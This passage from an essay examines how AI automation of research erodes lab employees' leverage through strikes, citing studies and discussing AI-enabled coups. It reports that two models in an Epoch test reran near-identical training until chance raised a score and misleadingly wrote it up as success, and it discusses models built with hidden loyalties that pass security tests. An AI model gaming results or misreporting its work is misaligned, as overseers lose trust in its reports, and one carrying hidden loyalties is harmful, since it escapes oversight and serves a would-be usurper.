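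Most real tasks fall somewhere between the two. A company could shorten the delay by letting an AI system choose the next experiment and accepting a worse choice, or by using the strike to prepare work that the researchers can check quickly when they return. But V will probably rise with automation, because faster research makes more progress in a month.

Readers of a note by Kwa, a METR researcher, discussed how much the tasks left to humans can slow the rest of the work. Suppose programmers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, output could only double. The people doing the remaining work could also stop all output by refusing to do it.

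Safety checks are unusually easy to skip because a model can be trained without them. Leaving out a test for deception causes no immediate technical problem, while a mistake in designing a training run may ruin it. Safety researchers who walk out therefore delay a model only if managers want their approval or if a law or binding policy requires it.

### What AI can do without the staff today

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence of how far automation has gone. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed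 that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which does not mean that AI does 80 per cent of the research.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The lack of a bottleneck might suggest that the need for human work will not slow Anthropic for long, but it is weak evidence of how Claude would manage if the researchers left, because METR studied a company where they were all working.

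*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more productive researchers must have become for AI progress to double in speed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms, so doubling its speed through research alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter about equally, research labour must rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to roughly ten times. She stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

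Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If she is right, a researcher who leaves takes away ten times as much labour as before. In Greenblatt's model of research progress, a three-month walkout by half of a lab's research labour would delay the next model by about a month. If progress were twice as fast as before, that delay would equal two months of progress at the old pace. The loss would be smaller if the remaining staff could also direct the strikers' AI agents. This is plausible for routine experiments, but less so for a project that only its leader understands.

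On 10 November 2026, Anthropic also declared that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its safety policy sets out two ways to meet the threshold, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of it.

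The announcement is therefore not evidence that Anthropic can do without its researchers. The day before, the company had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem close to replacing them all. But managers who expect the next models to do much more of the research may also expect a strike to become less damaging, and may try to put off a dispute until those models are ready.

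A test by Epoch AI, a research group, suggests that people still supply the most important ideas in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and asked each to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, once adjusted for the extra training time it needed, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

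Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, then misleadingly wrote up the results as a success. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it. A lab that lost its researchers today could keep running experiments, but it would have weaker ideas and no reliable way to tell which results were real. Managers could skip checking the results, but they would risk spending months on a method that did not work. However, the test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye emphasise that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

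*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also tested AI models on tasks done by Epoch AI's own employees, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. A company could not run on work that was two-thirds complete, but a much smaller staff might be able to finish it. In a partial walkout, managers might then need only enough people to correct what the AI systems produce.

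On this evidence, a large walkout today would seriously delay a frontier lab's next model, but the evidence may soon be out of date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027, and research there could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Simple extrapolations often fail, but staff who wait for certainty could act too late. DeepMind's union drive began in February 2025 and still had no ballot 22 months later. A similar drive that started elsewhere today and moved at the same pace would still have no ballot most of a year after the end of 2027.

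### The last people the company needs

Automation could make a few people more powerful for a time. If AI does 99 per cent of the research but the company still needs people for the rest, those people can stop the whole programme. *AI 2027* describes a period when most of the fictional company's staff can no longer contribute anything useful, but the best researchers still help because the AI systems have not fully learned their judgement about which ideas to pursue.

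A group of ten is easier to organise than a large workforce, as Olson argued, but it is also easier to buy off. In the table, a threatened strike that the company cannot work around adds $600 million to the expected cost of refusing the staff's demand. If managers spent that much to keep 1,000 researchers, each would get $600,000, about half of what an average Anthropic employee costs in a year. Ten researchers would get $60 million each. Some would turn it down, but the strike would fail if enough of them accepted.

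Managers can also choose who the ten will be. As automation advances, they can keep people in central roles who agree with the company's plans or have never signed a letter. They don't have to dismiss anyone, because they can move likely objectors to other projects. The ten could then be cut off from former colleagues who would have supported them, and could be asked to record their reasoning so that the next model can learn from it.

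The last researchers a company can't replace are therefore a poor substitute for a large workforce that can refuse. Their power depends on the character of a few people and could disappear with the next model. They might still win a short delay if they agreed in advance on what would make them stop working, before managers knew which of them mattered most.

### Taking power without many people's help

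*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues more broadly that people lose a check on leaders who no longer need their cooperation. Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed the help of many soldiers, officials, technicians and others, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

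Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that pass security tests and act on those loyalties once an army has adopted them. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and gradually gain power by using the systems' superhuman skill at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

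Lab employees are an obstacle to the second and third of these plans. An executive who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty today would probably need engineers to alter its training and testers to overlook the result, and any of them could refuse or tell somebody. If AI systems did the engineering and testing, the executive might need no one else. But employees can also fail as a safeguard. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the directors who were supposed to oversee him.

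The argument assumes that AI systems would obey one person even in an attempt to seize power. Companies could train them to refuse. The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose include rules against such misuse, outside checks for hidden loyalties in models, and access to the strongest systems for several institutions. A model that refuses to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, could do part of what a reluctant officer does now. But whoever controls its training could remove the refusal, so people outside the company would need to be able to inspect the model.

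A would-be dictator would also have to overcome armies, courts and rival AI companies, all of which still rely on people. Automating a lab's research would not be enough to do that, but it could remove the employees best placed to notice the plan while it was still easy to stop.

### When few employees know what the newest system can do

Employees cannot object to a system they don't know about, and they cannot judge their bargaining power without seeing how much of their work the newest model can do. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than anything the public can use, and that the recent acceleration is visible only if those models are counted. Managers who have seen the internal models' results would enter a dispute knowing the likely value of d, while most of the staff would have to guess it.

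*AI 2027* describes a system whose full abilities are known only to a small group made up of the project team, company leaders, security staff and some government officials, and to spies who have infiltrated the company. Labs have good reasons for such restrictions, because a competitor or a foreign government could steal a dangerous model. Keeping a project secret from colleagues usually slows it down, because they can't help with it. But when AI systems can do the work instead, a company can leave out most of its staff with hardly any delay.

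Security measures could also make organising harder. Zinner describes Anthropic's plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This would help catch a spy or a misaligned model. It might also show managers which engineers had begun to discuss refusing to work. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends to use the system this way, but staff would be wise to ask for a written rule against it before the system is running.

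Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests that labs publish the share of their AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Staff could use the first figure to estimate how long a walkout would still matter. But a company-wide average could mislead them, because it would not show whether AI could do the few tasks that currently slow down all the others.

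### What could outlast the staff's bargaining power

If staff expect to lose their power, they can try to trade it now for something that lasts. A promise from management is the easiest thing to get and probably the least useful. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology, according to Lovely. Google kept neither that commitment nor the public promise on weapons it made after the Maven protest. Lovely describes promises with nothing to back them up as "marketing". If a company keeps a promise only because it fears its researchers, it will break the promise once it stops fearing them.

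Contract rights are harder to withdraw, but some become less useful as automation advances. The right to refuse a project on moral grounds, which DeepMind's staff want, gives employees little leverage once managers can give the project to an AI system. A clause that let employees keep their unvested shares if they resigned over a breach of the company's safety policy would stay useful for longer, as would a right to speak publicly about risks after leaving, because both protect people who know something important, whether or not the company still needs their labour.

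The limited voting rights attached to Anthropic's special stock for employees do not depend on scarce skills either. A researcher whose work AI has taken over would have as much say as before while still employed there. But management decides whom to employ, so it could end up choosing who votes. Staff could ask to keep their votes for several years after leaving, and to vote on a decision to let AI systems run research without human approval.

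Laws can last longest, because a government's power over a company does not come from doing its research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. It also calls for the government to be able to block risky training, and suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. With such a wait, labs could not legally skip human checks, even if skipping them were technically easy. This would keep the people who carry out those checks in the right-hand columns of the table.

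Companies are unlikely to provide all of this by themselves. Zinner notes that Anthropic's policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Researchers can help get such measures into law while officials still depend on their expertise, and can ask employers to support a specific bill as part of settling a dispute. They would do best to seek rules that give power to someone else, such as an inspector who can enter the lab or an independent director who can stop a training run. A rule that relies on staff to report violations will weaken as fewer of them see the work.
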